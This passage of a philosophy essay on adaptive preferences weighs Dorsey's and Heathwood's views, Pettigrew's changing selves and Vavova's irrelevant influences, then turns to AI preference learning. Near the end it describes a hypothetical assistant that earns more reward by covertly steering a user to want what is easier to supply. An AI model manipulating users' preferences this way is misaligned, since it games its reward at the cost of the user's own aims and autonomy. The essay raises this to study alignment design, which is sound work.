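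This choice has the same structure as the original one. Faith will want to stay a pilot only if she keeps thinking, so on Dorsey's view this desire can't count in favour of continuing to think. His view therefore implies that she has more reason to sign up now, which Heathwood thinks is false. Most people would, if anything, tell her to take her time over such a big decision. Heathwood doesn't rely on this advice, though. He stipulates that she already has all the relevant information and can fully imagine each life, so more thought wouldn't improve her judgement. It would just make being a pilot appeal to her in a way it hadn't before.

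Dorsey could say that thinking often shows us what we already value. If an hour's reflection would reveal that Faith had cared about life on Earth all along, then being a pilot was already good for her, and nothing has justified itself. The stipulation excludes this reply, but it also makes thinking longer less attractive. If Faith knew that the hour would change her tastes without teaching her anything, it would be much like a slow pill, and someone who thinks taking the pill is a mistake might well think the same about spending the hour.

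Heathwood thinks three features of Faith's story bias us towards the astronaut career: we dislike drugs that decide major questions for us, she has long wanted to be an astronaut, and being an astronaut sounds like a greater achievement than being a pilot. To avoid these biases, he introduces Riesen, who has to paint his new house white or grey because local rules allow nothing else. The colours cost the same, last equally long and are equally good, and Riesen has never had a view about what colour his house should be.

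After imagining both white and grey, Riesen prefers white, but he would prefer grey if he thought about it longer. He knows he will be glad of whichever colour he picks and will always prefer it. Thinking longer wouldn't annoy him or keep him from anything more useful. On Dorsey's view he has more reason to pick white now, but surely it doesn't matter whether he does that or thinks longer and picks grey.

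In his 2018 article, Dorsey suggests three answers to a question from David Sobel, who asked why a person with a passing whim for something she can't have shouldn't take a pill that would make her want something attainable instead. Dorsey first says that he doesn't share the intuition behind the question if the person would be at least as happy to keep her frustrated whim. Second, he says that welfare scores might also give reasons, perhaps weak ones, which could outweigh a mere whim. Finally, he doubts that a preference bears on a person's good at all if she doesn't care whether she satisfies it or swaps it for another.

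The last answer fits Riesen well. If, unlike Faith, he really doesn't mind whether he gets white or comes to love grey, then by this standard he loses nothing by continuing to think. But the answer is awkward if the painter is at the door and Riesen isn't going to think any longer. His preference for white surely gives him some reason to ask for it, even if he would have been equally content to change his mind. Dorsey would have to find this reason elsewhere, perhaps in the pleasure of looking at the house. If Riesen instead loves white and dreads becoming a person who likes grey, it is less obvious that what he does makes no difference.

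### The depression cure

Heathwood's last example is harder for Dorsey. Steven has major depression, and two drugs would each cure him completely and permanently. As a side effect, Drug C makes people prefer cold weather and Drug W makes them prefer warm weather. Steven will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold. Because of his depression, he doesn't care what weather he lives in or comes to prefer, or even whether he will later live in a climate he likes.

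Obviously he should take Drug C. But he will like the cold only if he takes it, so on Dorsey's view this can't count in its favour. Dorsey's article allows that there may sometimes be no fact about what a person will want until she chooses, and that what she ought to do is then indeterminate. That may be sensible for some choices, but there is nothing indeterminate about which drug Steven should take. (Sidgwick's view has trouble here too, unless imagining thirty miserable winters would stir a desire in a man too depressed to care.)

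Heathwood thinks this is a problem for anyone who wants Faith to become an astronaut. I am not convinced, because there are at least two ways to get both cases right. A defender of Dorsey can point out that once Steven is cured, he will presumably want to live in a climate he likes, whatever climate that is. He will have this general want whichever drug he takes, so the ban permits it to count, and only Drug C will satisfy it. The parallel want for a job she likes doesn't favor Faith's pill, because she will have such a job either way. Heathwood could stipulate that Steven never forms this general want, and Drug C would still seem better, since on Drug W he would spend every winter wishing for sun.

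The other way is to treat frustration and satisfaction differently. Dorsey's ban, as worded, covers only facts that count *in favour* of an act. Someone could accept it and add that creating a want and leaving it frustrated counts against an act. Drug W would do that to Steven, but Drug C wouldn't. Faith's pill would create a want and satisfy it, which on this view gives her no reason to take it, and she would lose the career she wants now. Many people similarly think that it is wrong to have a child who will be miserable, but that nobody has to have one who will be happy. They find that asymmetry hard to explain, and it would be no easier to explain for wants.

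### Bad beforehand, good afterwards

Faith's two lives are equally good by stipulation, but people who adapt often start with a choice between a better life and a worse one. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can then be bad for a person from one point in time and good for her from another. She relies on the idea of a *transformative experience*, such as becoming a parent, which a person can't fully imagine beforehand and which changes what she cares about.

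Suppose Nadia, at eighteen, can train as a nurse in the city or keep house in a village where women don't train for anything. Either life will change her, and in the village she will come to prefer housekeeping because nothing else is open to her. The figures show how good each life would be for her from eighteen on.

| When we ask | Nursing | Keeping house |
|---|---|---|
| At 18, before either life has changed her | 9 | 6 |
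| At 40, after years in the village | 3 | 6 |

She would do better to leave at eighteen, even though she would end up content in the village, but to stay at forty, because by then she loves running the house and would find the wards exhausting. These verdicts don't conflict, because in the first row we compare two lives, each with the attitudes she would develop by living it, and in the second we compare what the two lives offer the woman she has become by forty.

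Terlazzo thinks both claims hold on all the most widely defended theories of well-being. It is easy to see how they might on a desire theory. They might also hold on a theory that counts friendship and skill as good whether or not anyone wants them, because Nadia at forty may have friends and skills in the village that she would lose by leaving.

In this example we can object to the village without Dorsey's ban. Even when we count the wants that each choice would create, staying comes out worse, by 6 to 9. An aunt who advises Nadia at eighteen can't defend staying just by predicting that she will like it. A visitor who meets Nadia at forty may rightly think it was a pity that she came to want this life, but it doesn't follow that she would gain by giving it up.

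### Weighing present and future selves

At eighteen, Nadia might be horrified by the contented housewife she could become. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew describes a similar difficulty in deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might favour remaining child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour parenthood. He concluded that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values.

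A collective needs some way of reaching a decision. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of how much each self values an outcome. For Faith, let a be the weight on her present self and 1 − a the weight on her future self, and ignore her past. Being an astronaut scores 10 for both, so its average is 10. Being a pilot scores 4 for Faith now and 10 for Faith after the pill, so its average is

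4a + 10(1 − a) = 10 − 6a.

Taking the pill is therefore the worse option if Faith gives her present self any weight, and an equally good one if she gives it none. Dorsey's verdict follows without a ban on self-justifying acts, because the desire the pill would create does count in favour of taking it, but not enough to make up for what Faith thinks now.

Now suppose the pill would make her love being a pilot even more than she would have loved being an astronaut, so that the later score is 12. The average is then 12 − 8a, which exceeds 10 when a is below 1/4, so a bigger improvement can outweigh stronger present desires against the change.

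| How pill-taking Faith would later score being a pilot | The pill wins if the weight on present Faith is |
|---|---|
| 10 | never (it ties at 0) |
| 12 | below 1/4 |
| 16 | below 1/2 |
| 22 | below 2/3 |

Pettigrew thinks rationality sets few strict limits on how much weight the present should get. He suggests giving more weight to selves who are more closely connected to the present one, for instance by shared memories and values. Faith after the pill would share fewer of her present values than Faith the astronaut would, so she should probably get less weight. He also gives some weight to past selves, partly because we benefit from sacrifices they made. If Faith spent her twenties training for space and that younger self would also score being a pilot at 4, then a later score of 12 is enough only if the weights on her past and present add up to less than 1/4.

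We can apply the same weighting to Heathwood's other cases. Suppose Riesen now scores white at 6 and grey at 5, but would later score whichever colour he ended up with at 6. The weighted averages are 6 for white and 6 − a for grey, so he should pick white, though by a small margin if a is small. Heathwood would call even a small margin a mistake. Steven cares about nothing at present. If his later scores would be 10 with Drug C and 4 with Drug W, the averages are 10(1 − a) and 4(1 − a), so he should choose Drug C unless his present self gets all the weight. This is the answer everyone wants about Steven, and the same method also gives the answer Dorsey wants about Faith.

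Heathwood could also object to the case where the later score is 12 and a is 1/2. The average for the pill is then 8, so Faith should refuse it, even though taking it would be better for her on his theory of well-being. He considers it nearly a truism that a person has most prudential reason to do what is most in her interest. Pettigrew can reply that he is asking what it is rational for Faith to choose given everything her selves value, which may include more than her own welfare. It is also unclear what makes 12 after the pill more than 10 without it, since nobody ever has both sets of values at once and can compare them. The thresholds in the table depend entirely on that comparison.

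### Bare persons

If Faith gives her present self no weight, she should exchange any of her aims for one that would bring a higher score. The political philosopher John Rawls thought this a strange way to think of a person. St. Jules's *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* quotes a 1982 passage in which Rawls complains that theories of this kind turn us into *bare persons*, willing "even to abandon attachments and loyalties" if doing so promises greater overall satisfaction.

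Richard Arneson's 2006 example shows what such a person would have to accept. Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, has particular family and friends, and loves philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will make him want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and assures him that he will be better satisfied over his lifetime. A bare person takes the pill. We might refuse for Sam's sake, but that isn't a prudential reason, and in any case we could suppose that Sam gets a pill too.

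One could reply to Rawls by accepting the description. As St. Jules observes, Arneson might care more about being satisfied than about Sam, philosophy and the rest put together, in which case he would be following his own values by taking the pill. St. Jules also quotes a remark by Arneson that could serve as another reply, though it doesn't mention Rawls. Arneson writes that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. Someone who agrees can say that attachments are replaceable, in the sense that a person who loses one set and gains another need not be worse off.

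St. Jules finds this unsatisfactory because it would give us no reason, for the friend's sake, to stop him from swallowing the pill. In St. Jules's view, a man who prefers to keep his attachments would be worse off without them, however satisfied he became. We should satisfy the preferences people have, but we have no reason to create new preferences just so that they can be satisfied. Ignoring the wants the pill would create also differs from failing to save for old age. A young man who saves nothing neglects wants he is going to have, whereas if Arneson refuses the pill, he will never have the love of sermons it would have given him. St. Jules considers a compromise on which taking the pill would be better if it raised satisfaction by enough, much as Faith's pill is the better option at 12 when the weight on her present self is small. But St. Jules thinks that even this imposes too much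 on the man as he is.

Rawls seems right about what attachment is. A husband who would trade Sam for a slightly more satisfying life with television isn't devoted to Sam. But Rawls's point concerns someone deciding whether to give up an attachment, and Arneson's friend made no such decision. Most people whose preferences adapt are like the friend rather than Faith. Nobody offered the trombonist a choice between loving the trumpet and loving the trombone, and she can be glad of her trombone without ever having been willing to trade the trumpet for it. If Arneson's friend now spends contented evenings listening to sermons, his old companions may miss him badly, but it is hard to see why they should secretly give him an antidote for his own good.

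## How should you deliberate once you know that a desire has adapted?

Arneson's friend swallowed his pill by accident, and his old companions had to decide whether to do anything about it. The trombonist has to decide for herself. She knows she came to prefer the trombone because her lips ruled out the trumpet, and she still prefers it. An observer could use these facts to predict her choice, but the prediction wouldn't settle what she should do.

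### Thinking about trombones and thinking about wants

When people deliberate, they mostly think about what they might do or get, and seldom about their own desires. The philosophers Philip Pettit and Michael Smith distinguish two roles a desire can play in a decision. A desire is in the *background* if it helps to move the person, whether or not she thinks about it. It is also in the *foreground* if she notices that she has it and counts the fact that an option would satisfy it as a justification for choosing that option. Suppose Ana takes her umbrella because it is raining. She would leave it behind if she didn't mind getting wet, so a desire is in the background, but she need not think about that desire. Pettit and Smith hold that there is always a desire in the background of a decision, but only sometimes one in the foreground.

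Adaptation affects these two kinds of deliberation differently. Suppose the trombonist reasons in the foreground: "I'd rather play the trombone, so I'll buy one." Remembering that her lips shaped this preference doesn't make her premise false, because she would still rather play the trombone. It can only make her doubt that the premise supports her conclusion.

If the desire stays in the background, she has no such premise to doubt. She thinks about the trombone's tone, its price and the band down the road. Her adaptation affects which facts occur to her and how much they seem to matter, much as Scanlon thinks a desire directs a person's attention. Resolving to ignore her preference would then do little good, since it isn't one of the considerations she is weighing. She would do better to look for considerations she has left out, such as the solo trumpet music she used to love.

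Some philosophers think that the fact that a person desires something is never itself a normative reason, a view that *Desires, Reasons, and Causes* (Darwall 2003) attributes to Jonathan Dancy. But Dancy could still let a trombonist treat her liking for the trombone as a sign that she will practise. People also consider their desires in order to manage them, as when a smoker goes for a swim because he is craving a cigarette.

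John Broome has asked whether anyone can reason *with* preferences, rather than only *about* them. Reasoning with beliefs is familiar. If Ana believes that the shop shuts at five and that it is now six, she can conclude that the shop is shut without thinking about her beliefs. Suppose the trombonist prefers the trombone to the trumpet and the trumpet to the piano, but has not yet compared the trombone with the piano. If she tells herself that she has the first two preferences and so must have the third, she is describing her own mind, and she is wrong, because she has not yet formed the third. If she tells herself that the trombone is better than the trumpet and the trumpet better than the piano, she is reasoning with beliefs about which instruments are better. It is hard to find a way to reason directly from two preferences to a third.

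Someone who discovers that a preference has adapted may not be able to reason directly to a new preference, but she can still reason her way to a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one conception, which Broome shares, on which practical reasoning ends in an intention. The Encyclopedia also observes that emotions can be justified or unjustified even though we don't usually form or change them by deliberating, and preferences may be similar. So a trombonist whose preference has adapted can sensibly decide to try the trumpet without first arguing herself into wanting it.

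### When an unavailable option matters

While she can't play the trumpet, her low opinion of it makes no difference to what she should choose. Her opinion matters if the trumpet becomes available again, if she considers looking for a way to play it, or if she is about to do something she can't easily undo.

A fox who has lost interest in the grapes has no motive to find out whether there is a ladder, so he may go on believing that they are out of reach for years after somebody has put one up. He can check this belief without first deciding what he thinks of grapes, because it concerns only whether he can reach them. If the trombonist has only a schoolteacher's word that nothing can be done about her lips, she could easily call a specialist. Someone who still longed for the trumpet would probably have called already. Knowing that she lost interest because the trumpet was out of reach gives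 her a reason to ask how she knows that it is.

A lasting commitment calls for more care than a choice that can soon be made again. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* points out that some choices come only once, such as whether to start graduate school straight after college or take a year off. On Richard Brandt's view, as the chapter presents it, a person facing such a choice must examine where her inclinations came from to choose rationally. This seems right for choosing a career but excessive for choosing a sandwich, since she can order a different one tomorrow. But examining her inclinations takes time, and the place at graduate school may go to someone else while she does it. It may be wiser to ask for a deferral than to rush the examination.

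### What learning the origin does

Suppose a thermometer reads 20 degrees, and Ana concludes that the room is at 20 degrees. Then she learns that the needle has been stuck for a month. She has lost her evidence, though she has no new reason to think the room is warmer or colder. Philosophers call a fact like this an *undercutting defeater*, because it removes the support that a consideration gave without supporting the opposite conclusion.

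Learning how one came to hold a belief can have the same effect. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) imagines discovering that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. She should then doubt it, since the hypnotist could have planted the belief whether or not it was true. Other cases are less clear. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction about meaning, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen had chosen Oxford, and he was disturbed that this might be why he accepted the distinction.

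Vavova calls an influence on a belief *irrelevant* if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Such influences are so common that if they always made a belief irrational, we would have to give up nearly everything we believe. She argues that learning of one should lower a person's confidence only when it is evidence that she has made an error. Ronald Dworkin suggested that someone with good arguments for her view can count it as luck that her upbringing led her to it. Vavova replies that this would allow people to ignore even the most damning evidence about how they came to their views.

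Her argument is about beliefs. To extend it to desires, we need something that a desire can be right or wrong about, as the thermometer can be about the temperature.

Alex Gregory thinks that a desire to do something is a belief that one has a reason to do it. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, illustrates the idea with someone who wants a coffee, remembers that it would be his third before noon, infers that it would make him feel sick, and stops wanting it. If Gregory is right, the trombonist stopped believing that she had reason to play the trumpet when she stopped wanting to play it, and she should be suspicious of that change if she learned nothing about trumpets that would justify it.

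McCormack thinks Gregory exaggerates how closely desires follow evidence, and compares them instead to perceptions, in which things appear good to us. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has measured them. In the same way, the trumpet might still not appeal to the trombonist after she has concluded that there is nothing wrong with it. On this view she needn't blame herself for failing to feel differently, but she shouldn't treat the feeling as a judgment of the trumpet's worth. McCormack adds that what a person desires depends on how she represents things to herself, so new evidence can change her desires indirectly. Listening to a good trumpeter for an evening might change the trombonist's desires more than arguing with herself would.

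A value theorist can ask whether the trombonist would have ended up with the same preference however good or bad the instruments were. For the trumpet, the answer seems to be yes. She thought highly of it until her lips failed, and might well have lost interest in it even if it had been twice as good. If so, she can learn about as much from her coolness towards it as Ana could from the stuck needle. But if the trombone had been tedious to play, she would probably have noticed by now. The same history can therefore undermine her opinion of the trumpet while leaving her opinion of the trombone largely intact.

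On a Humean theory, a basic desire isn't an opinion, so its history can't undercut it. On some versions of the theory, it could still matter if she minds how she acquired the desire, or if thinking about her lips changes what she wants. She can also check any beliefs her desire depends on, such as that bands rarely need another trumpeter. But if she still simply likes the trombone better after all this, a Humean has no further question about her ranking. Dworkin's reply also looks much better here than it did for beliefs, since she can consider herself lucky that her lips led her to an instrument she loves.

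Even a value theorist shouldn't tell her to go back to her old ranking. If her coolness towards the trumpet is unreliable, she is left without a reliable opinion of it either way, because her old passion for it may have had an equally accidental source, such as a cousin who played one. Similarly, the grapes may have been sour even if the fox called them sour only because he couldn't reach them.

Vavova also considers the view that the same evidence can make it rational for one person to believe something and another to disbelieve it. People who hold this view needn't worry merely because they could have believed otherwise, but they can still discover that they have violated their own standards. Preferences seem to allow even more latitude, since few of us think there is one correct ranking of brass instruments. The trombonist needn't be troubled that she would have preferred the trumpet if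 she had different lips, but she should be troubled if she finds that she loves the trombone for being loud and dislikes the trumpet for the same reason.

### The trumpet comes back

Suppose she bought the trombone and has played it in a local band for two years when the surgeon offers to reshape her lips. She asks herself what she would like best now, and her ranking is still

trombone ≻ trumpet ≻ piano.

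On the simple desire-based theory, she can turn the surgeon down at once, but on most other theories she should first look at why she ranks the instruments this way. She may not have reconsidered some of her reasons since the time when playing the trumpet was impossible for her.

| What she tells herself | Does it hold now that the trumpet is possible? |
|---|---|
| I can't play the trumpet | No |
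| The trombone has a mellow tone | Yes, but the trumpet may have other merits |
| Trumpeters are show-offs | Doubtful: she began to think so after her lips failed her, and she doesn't mind saxophonists who show off |
| My band needs a trombone | Yes, though with different lips she might never have joined it |
| I play the trombone well | Yes, but with practice she might play the trumpet well too |

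Her place in the band is a good reason to keep playing the trombone, even if she came by it accidentally. Adapted preferences often gain support this way, because people build their lives around them, as Nadia did in the village. But the trombonist's two years of practice are a reason to continue only to the extent that switching would waste a skill she could go on using, since she can't get those years back whatever she decides.

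Thinking won't tell her what it would be like to play the trumpet, but she might be able to find out. Suppose the surgeon can first inject a filler that has the same effect as the operation and wears off after three months. Let staying with the trombone be worth 10 to her. She expects the trumpet to be worth only 6, but if she has misjudged it, it would be worth 16. The operation and retraining would cost her 3. The trial would cost 0.5 and, for simplicity, would show her for certain which figure is right. If p is the chance that she has misjudged the trumpet, her three options are worth

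staying with the trombone: 10

operating at once: 16p + 6(1 − p) − 3 = 3 + 10p

trying first: 13p + 10(1 − p) − 0.5 = 9.5 + 3p.

The last line assumes that she has the operation only if the trial goes well. Trying first is better than staying with the trombone when p is more than 1/6. In the figures we invented earlier, p is 10 per cent for a preference formed with every option open and 30 per cent for an adapted one. The trial would be worth 9.8 to a woman who had always been able to play both instruments and preferred the trombone, so she should skip it. It would be worth 10.4 to the trombonist, so she should try the trumpet. If she had to choose without a trial, she should stay with the trombone, since operating at once is worth only 6.

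So the origin of her preference can give her a reason to investigate without giving her enough reason to change her mind. Some epistemologists similarly argue that learning of an irrelevant influence on a belief may justify checking it when abandoning it would be premature. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how burdensome it is. If the trombonist dreads reliving the old disappointment, so that the burden of the trial is 1 rather than 0.5, the trial is worth 9.9 and she can reasonably decline it.

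A real trial would be less informative. Three months is enough to learn how hard the trumpet is for a beginner, but she would be comparing it with an instrument she has played for two years. A fairer comparison would be with her first three months on the trombone, if she can remember them. The trial might also make her fond of the trumpet without showing her anything about it, as the extra hour of thought does in Heathwood's example. If she grows fond of almost anything she practises every day, her fondness for the trumpet by the end would be little evidence of whether she had misjudged it. Her experience with other instruments may help her tell whether the trial would create the liking. If it would, she has to decide instead how much weight to give the wants she would acquire.

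### When the standards have adapted too

The trombonist relied on her present standards when she went through her reasons. She used to care about brilliance and playing the tune, but now she cares about a warm tone that blends with other players. If the disappointment changed her standards along with her ranking, as it might for Eftekhari's car buyer, they will support the ranking whether or not it is any good, so she can't use them to test it.

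An essay on Big Think describes the same difficulty for beliefs. Someone who suspects that her upbringing made certain arguments seem compelling can't restore her confidence by reviewing them, since she would find them compelling in any case.

If she distrusts all her standards at once, she has nothing left to judge with, and no more reason to choose the trumpet than the trombone. Looking for checks that could have gone against her preference is more useful. For example, she can notice what she listens to at home. If she says she doesn't care for brilliance but listens to trumpet solos every evening, she is applying one standard when she listens and another when she thinks about her own playing.

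She could also ask herself for the ranking in more than one way. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim describes an experiment in which students chose between a job paying $31,500 with 15 days' holiday and one paying $36,500 with 5 days. Most chose the higher salary. The experimenters later showed them the first job again and asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday equally attractive. Most named a figure above $36,500, which implies they preferred the first job. Kim uses such reversals to argue that people often construct a preference when asked, rather than simply reporting one they already have.

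The trombonist might similarly ask herself whether she would rather have a trombone lesson or a trumpet lesson if each cost £30. On another day, she might ask what price would make the trumpet lesson as attractive as the trombone lesson at £30. If she picks the trombone lesson but would pay £35 for the trumpet lesson, her ranking is less settled than she thought. If her answers agree, she has ruled out one kind of instability, though thorough adaptation may have shaped both answers.

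Musicians who play both instruments can help too, since her disappointment hasn't affected their standards. They have their own histories, though, and they can tell her what the trumpet is like more reliably than whether she would love it.

Playing the trumpet may be the trombonist's best check on the adapted preference. The discouraged participants in Sjåstad's experiments enjoyed success more than they had predicted. If the same holds for instruments, the trombonist could learn more from briefly playing a trumpet than from reflecting at length.

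The check is weaker for someone whose standards adapted over a whole childhood. A woman who has learned that education is not for people like her may feel like an intruder in her first week at university. Her discomfort comes from the same upbringing as her reluctance to go, so it tells her little about whether education is worthwhile for her. The discomfort might take a year to wear off, and by then university might have changed what she values as well as what she knows about it. Since she can't separate these effects in advance, she has some reason to prefer whichever choice is easier to reverse. If she can leave after a term but can't easily apply again, she should go.

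## Should an AI system serve preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances?

The trombonist can test her preference by playing a trumpet for an evening or noticing what she listens to at home. An AI system acting for her may know only her past choices, and she made many of them in the years when she couldn't play the trumpet.

Many researchers in *AI alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, have proposed that systems learn people's preferences from their behaviour and then act to satisfy them. In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, a designer writes a *reward function*, which scores the results of a system's actions, and the system learns by trial and error to get a high total score. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the designer instead gives the system examples of a person's behaviour, and the system looks for a reward function that would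 make it sensible. If the system finds the right one, it can help the person get more of what she seems to want. Chatbot developers use a related method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of answers and the system learns to produce the kind they pick.

### What choices leave out

People don't always choose what they like best, so these methods need an assumption about how choices reflect preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, *Boltzmann rationality*. On this assumption, the probability that a person chooses an option c is proportional to

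exp(β × U(c)),

where U(c) is how much she can expect to value the option and β measures how reliably she chooses what she values more. If β is 0, she chooses at random. As β grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best option.

We can apply this to the two tenants, one of whom still longs for a garden while the other has stopped wanting one. Suppose β is 1 and the tenants value three kinds of home as follows.

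| | Flat with a balcony | Flat without a balcony | Home with a garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who longs for a garden | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Neighbour who has adapted | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Neither can afford a garden, so both choose between the two flats. The probability that each woman takes the balcony is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴) ≈ 0.73.

The value of the garden doesn't appear in this formula, so more choices of this kind wouldn't help a system tell the women apart. If gardens became affordable, the first woman would choose one about 99 per cent of the time and the second about 1 per cent.

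A system that has to make a recommendation must assume something about what a tenant wants, for example that she wants what similar tenants want. But if those tenants couldn't afford gardens either, their choices don't show whether they want them. Other behaviour might help, since a tenant who still wants a garden may linger over photographs of gardens. But someone who copes by not dwelling on what she can't have, as Baber thinks Jayamma does, would leave no such evidence, and a system could easily mistake her for someone who has adapted.

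Behaviour is an uncertain guide even to preferences among the options people do have. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's point from 2000 that many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A tenant who always takes the balcony may love balconies, slightly prefer them, or not care at all, since any choice is optimal for someone who values all her options equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that, without some assumption about how people reason, the data can't rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to get as little of what they want as possible. They suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. That should help a system recognise hasty mistakes, but it won't show which tenant wants a garden, because neither has made a mistake.

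### The first objections

Russell discussed the wider approach in *Human Compatible* (2019). As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report, he acknowledged that preferences are hard to infer from behaviour, that they change, that some people want to harm others, and that a system serving many people has to combine conflicting preferences.

Gabriel raised adaptation explicitly the following year. He compares several things a system might follow, including a person's instructions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, and her interests. He objects to following revealed preferences because people sometimes want what harms them, or want to restrict or harm others, and because preferences are adaptive. He quotes Sen's remark that someone who has had a life of misfortune and little hope may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than people from luckier backgrounds. Gabriel warns that a system that served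 such a person's preferences could be acting on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

Gabriel has in mind people who mistakenly believe they aren't entitled to hope for more than they have. If the mistake is the problem, a system could serve people's informed preferences, which idealised desire-based theories rely on. The woman who has learned that education is not for people like her might want to study if she knew what she was entitled to. But serving informed preferences wouldn't help with the trombonist's case, because she has her facts right. Gabriel adds that informed people can still have self-destructive aims.

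He therefore considers having systems promote people's interests, such as health, education and social relationships. Such a system wouldn't treat Jayamma's acceptance of her wages as evidence that they were high enough. It would offer little guidance on the trombone and the piano, though, because no plausible list of basic goods ranks one above the other. Gabriel also thinks interests are not enough when people's claims conflict, and he ends by looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

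### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic. They think people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and propose modelling this in three stages. Someone choosing an instrument, for example, first evaluates each one by separate standards, such as how warm it sounds and how easily she could join a band with it. She then weighs these evaluations against one another, as far as she can, and finally decides.

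Adaptation could occur at any of these stages. The girl from the town without women pilots may never include flying among the options she evaluates. Eftekhari's car buyer changes the weight she gives to fuel efficiency, and Leo, in one version of his story, changes what he counts as varied work. A system that stored only a final ranking couldn't tell these cases apart. One that modelled the stages might detect that the car buyer's commute was as long as ever, and ask her why fuel efficiency no longer mattered to her.

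On this view, preferences are data from which a system can learn what it ought to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that chatbot training already works this way. The people who compare answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, rather than whether they would want it for themselves. For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant as the target. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants. It leaves hard choices to her but helps her make an informed decision. It sometimes gives her values priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people.

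This resembles the value theorist's claim that wanting a thing doesn't make it worth pursuing. But the values in this proposal are largely the person's own, and they may have adapted too. If an assistant looked for the reasons behind the woman's reluctance to study, it might find a sincere belief that women like her should put their families first, and conclude that her preference was well founded. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They say that when preferences adapt to an oppressive environment, the new ones needn't be better informed or more rational than the old, so aiming at informed preferences doesn't settle which ones to serve. They think society has to decide collectively what counts as good assistance.

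### Satisfy, discount, ask or widen

Suppose 100 women who use an AI careers assistant all say they want a job and aren't interested in university. As in the earlier example of the patients, 30 have misjudged what they are turning down and 70 have not, and the assistant can't tell which are which. It could satisfy their preference by showing them only jobs, or discount it by showing them courses instead. It could also ask whether they would reconsider, or widen their options by adding one suitable course to the list of jobs.

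We can compare these policies using invented losses. A woman who has misjudged university loses 10 if she never takes an interest in it. A woman who has judged correctly loses 4 if courses replace the jobs she asked for. Every woman loses 0.5 by answering a question, which leads 12 of the 30 to think again. Every woman loses 0.2 by seeing one extra course, which leads 15 of the 30 to follow it up.

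| What the assistant does | Misjudgements that remain | Cost to the women of the policy itself | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the preference | 30 | 0 | 300 |
| Discounts it | 0 | 280 | 280 |
| Asks | 18 | 50 | 230 |
| Widens the options | 15 | 20 | 170 |

The first two policies score almost the same. Discounting does better only if more than 2 in 7 women (about 29 per cent) have misjudged university, and nobody is likely to know the proportion that exactly. The table also counts overriding a woman's stated wish as a nuisance worth 4, but she might see it as an insult. If the assistant discounted only the preferences of women from poor families, Begon's worry about epistemic injustice would apply to every poor woman who used the service.

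Asking respects the woman more, but she will answer from her adapted point of view. A specific question may work better than a general one. A woman who has adapted and one who is making the best of things may both say no to "Are you interested in university?", but "Would you go if the fees were paid and there was a nursery?" distinguishes between them.

Widening the options also provides the evidence that was missing in the tenants' case, since people who choose alike from a small set may choose differently from a larger one. But an assistant can usually widen only the range of options a person notices. It can show a tenant a house with a garden but can't lower the rent, and it can't raise Jayamma's wages by telling her about better-paid jobs that employers won't give to women. Repeated suggestions can also become pressure, like the doctor who mentions a cure at every appointment.

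Satisfying the preference becomes riskier over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems that closely follow users' past preferences will become outdated as users and society change. It also describes a feedback loop in which a system's recommendations enter its later training data, which makes users more alike and serves them less well. If the women see only jobs, they will click only on jobs, and the next version of the assistant will be trained on even more apparent evidence that they don't want to study.

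### Making people easier to please

An AI system may also cause the adaptation itself. Go back to the time when the trombonist still longed for the trumpet, and suppose that a course of exercises gives her a 30 per cent chance of being able to play it. Playing the trumpet would be worth 10 to her, so an assistant that helps her with the exercises can expect to produce

0.3 × 10 = 3.

Alternatively, the assistant could play her trombone music every day and keep mentioning how many trumpeters give up, until she is content with the trombone. She would certainly be able to play it, and by then it would be worth 8 to her. If designers reward the assistant for how satisfied she ends up, steering her towards the trombone earns the assistant more reward, even though nobody intended it. The assistant would be giving her something like Faith's pill without her choosing to take it. If the steering works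 only while she is unaware of it, it is also a covert influence in Colburn's sense.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, credit Russell's 2019 book, among other work, with the argument that systems built simply to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Russell is also one of their co-authors. They give the problem a mathematical form by extending the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system's action in one state of the world affects which state comes next and earns a reward. Their version adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind. The probability of the next situation is

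T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t and aₜ is the system's action. An action can therefore change θ as well as the world. Each θ comes with its own reward function R_θ, so the same event may score well by a person's old wants and badly by her new ones.

In this model, θ covers anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, including her beliefs, moods and preferences. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because current learning methods don't separate these things. If the fox decides that the grapes are sour, these methods may record the same change whether he has acquired a false belief or lost his taste for sweetness.

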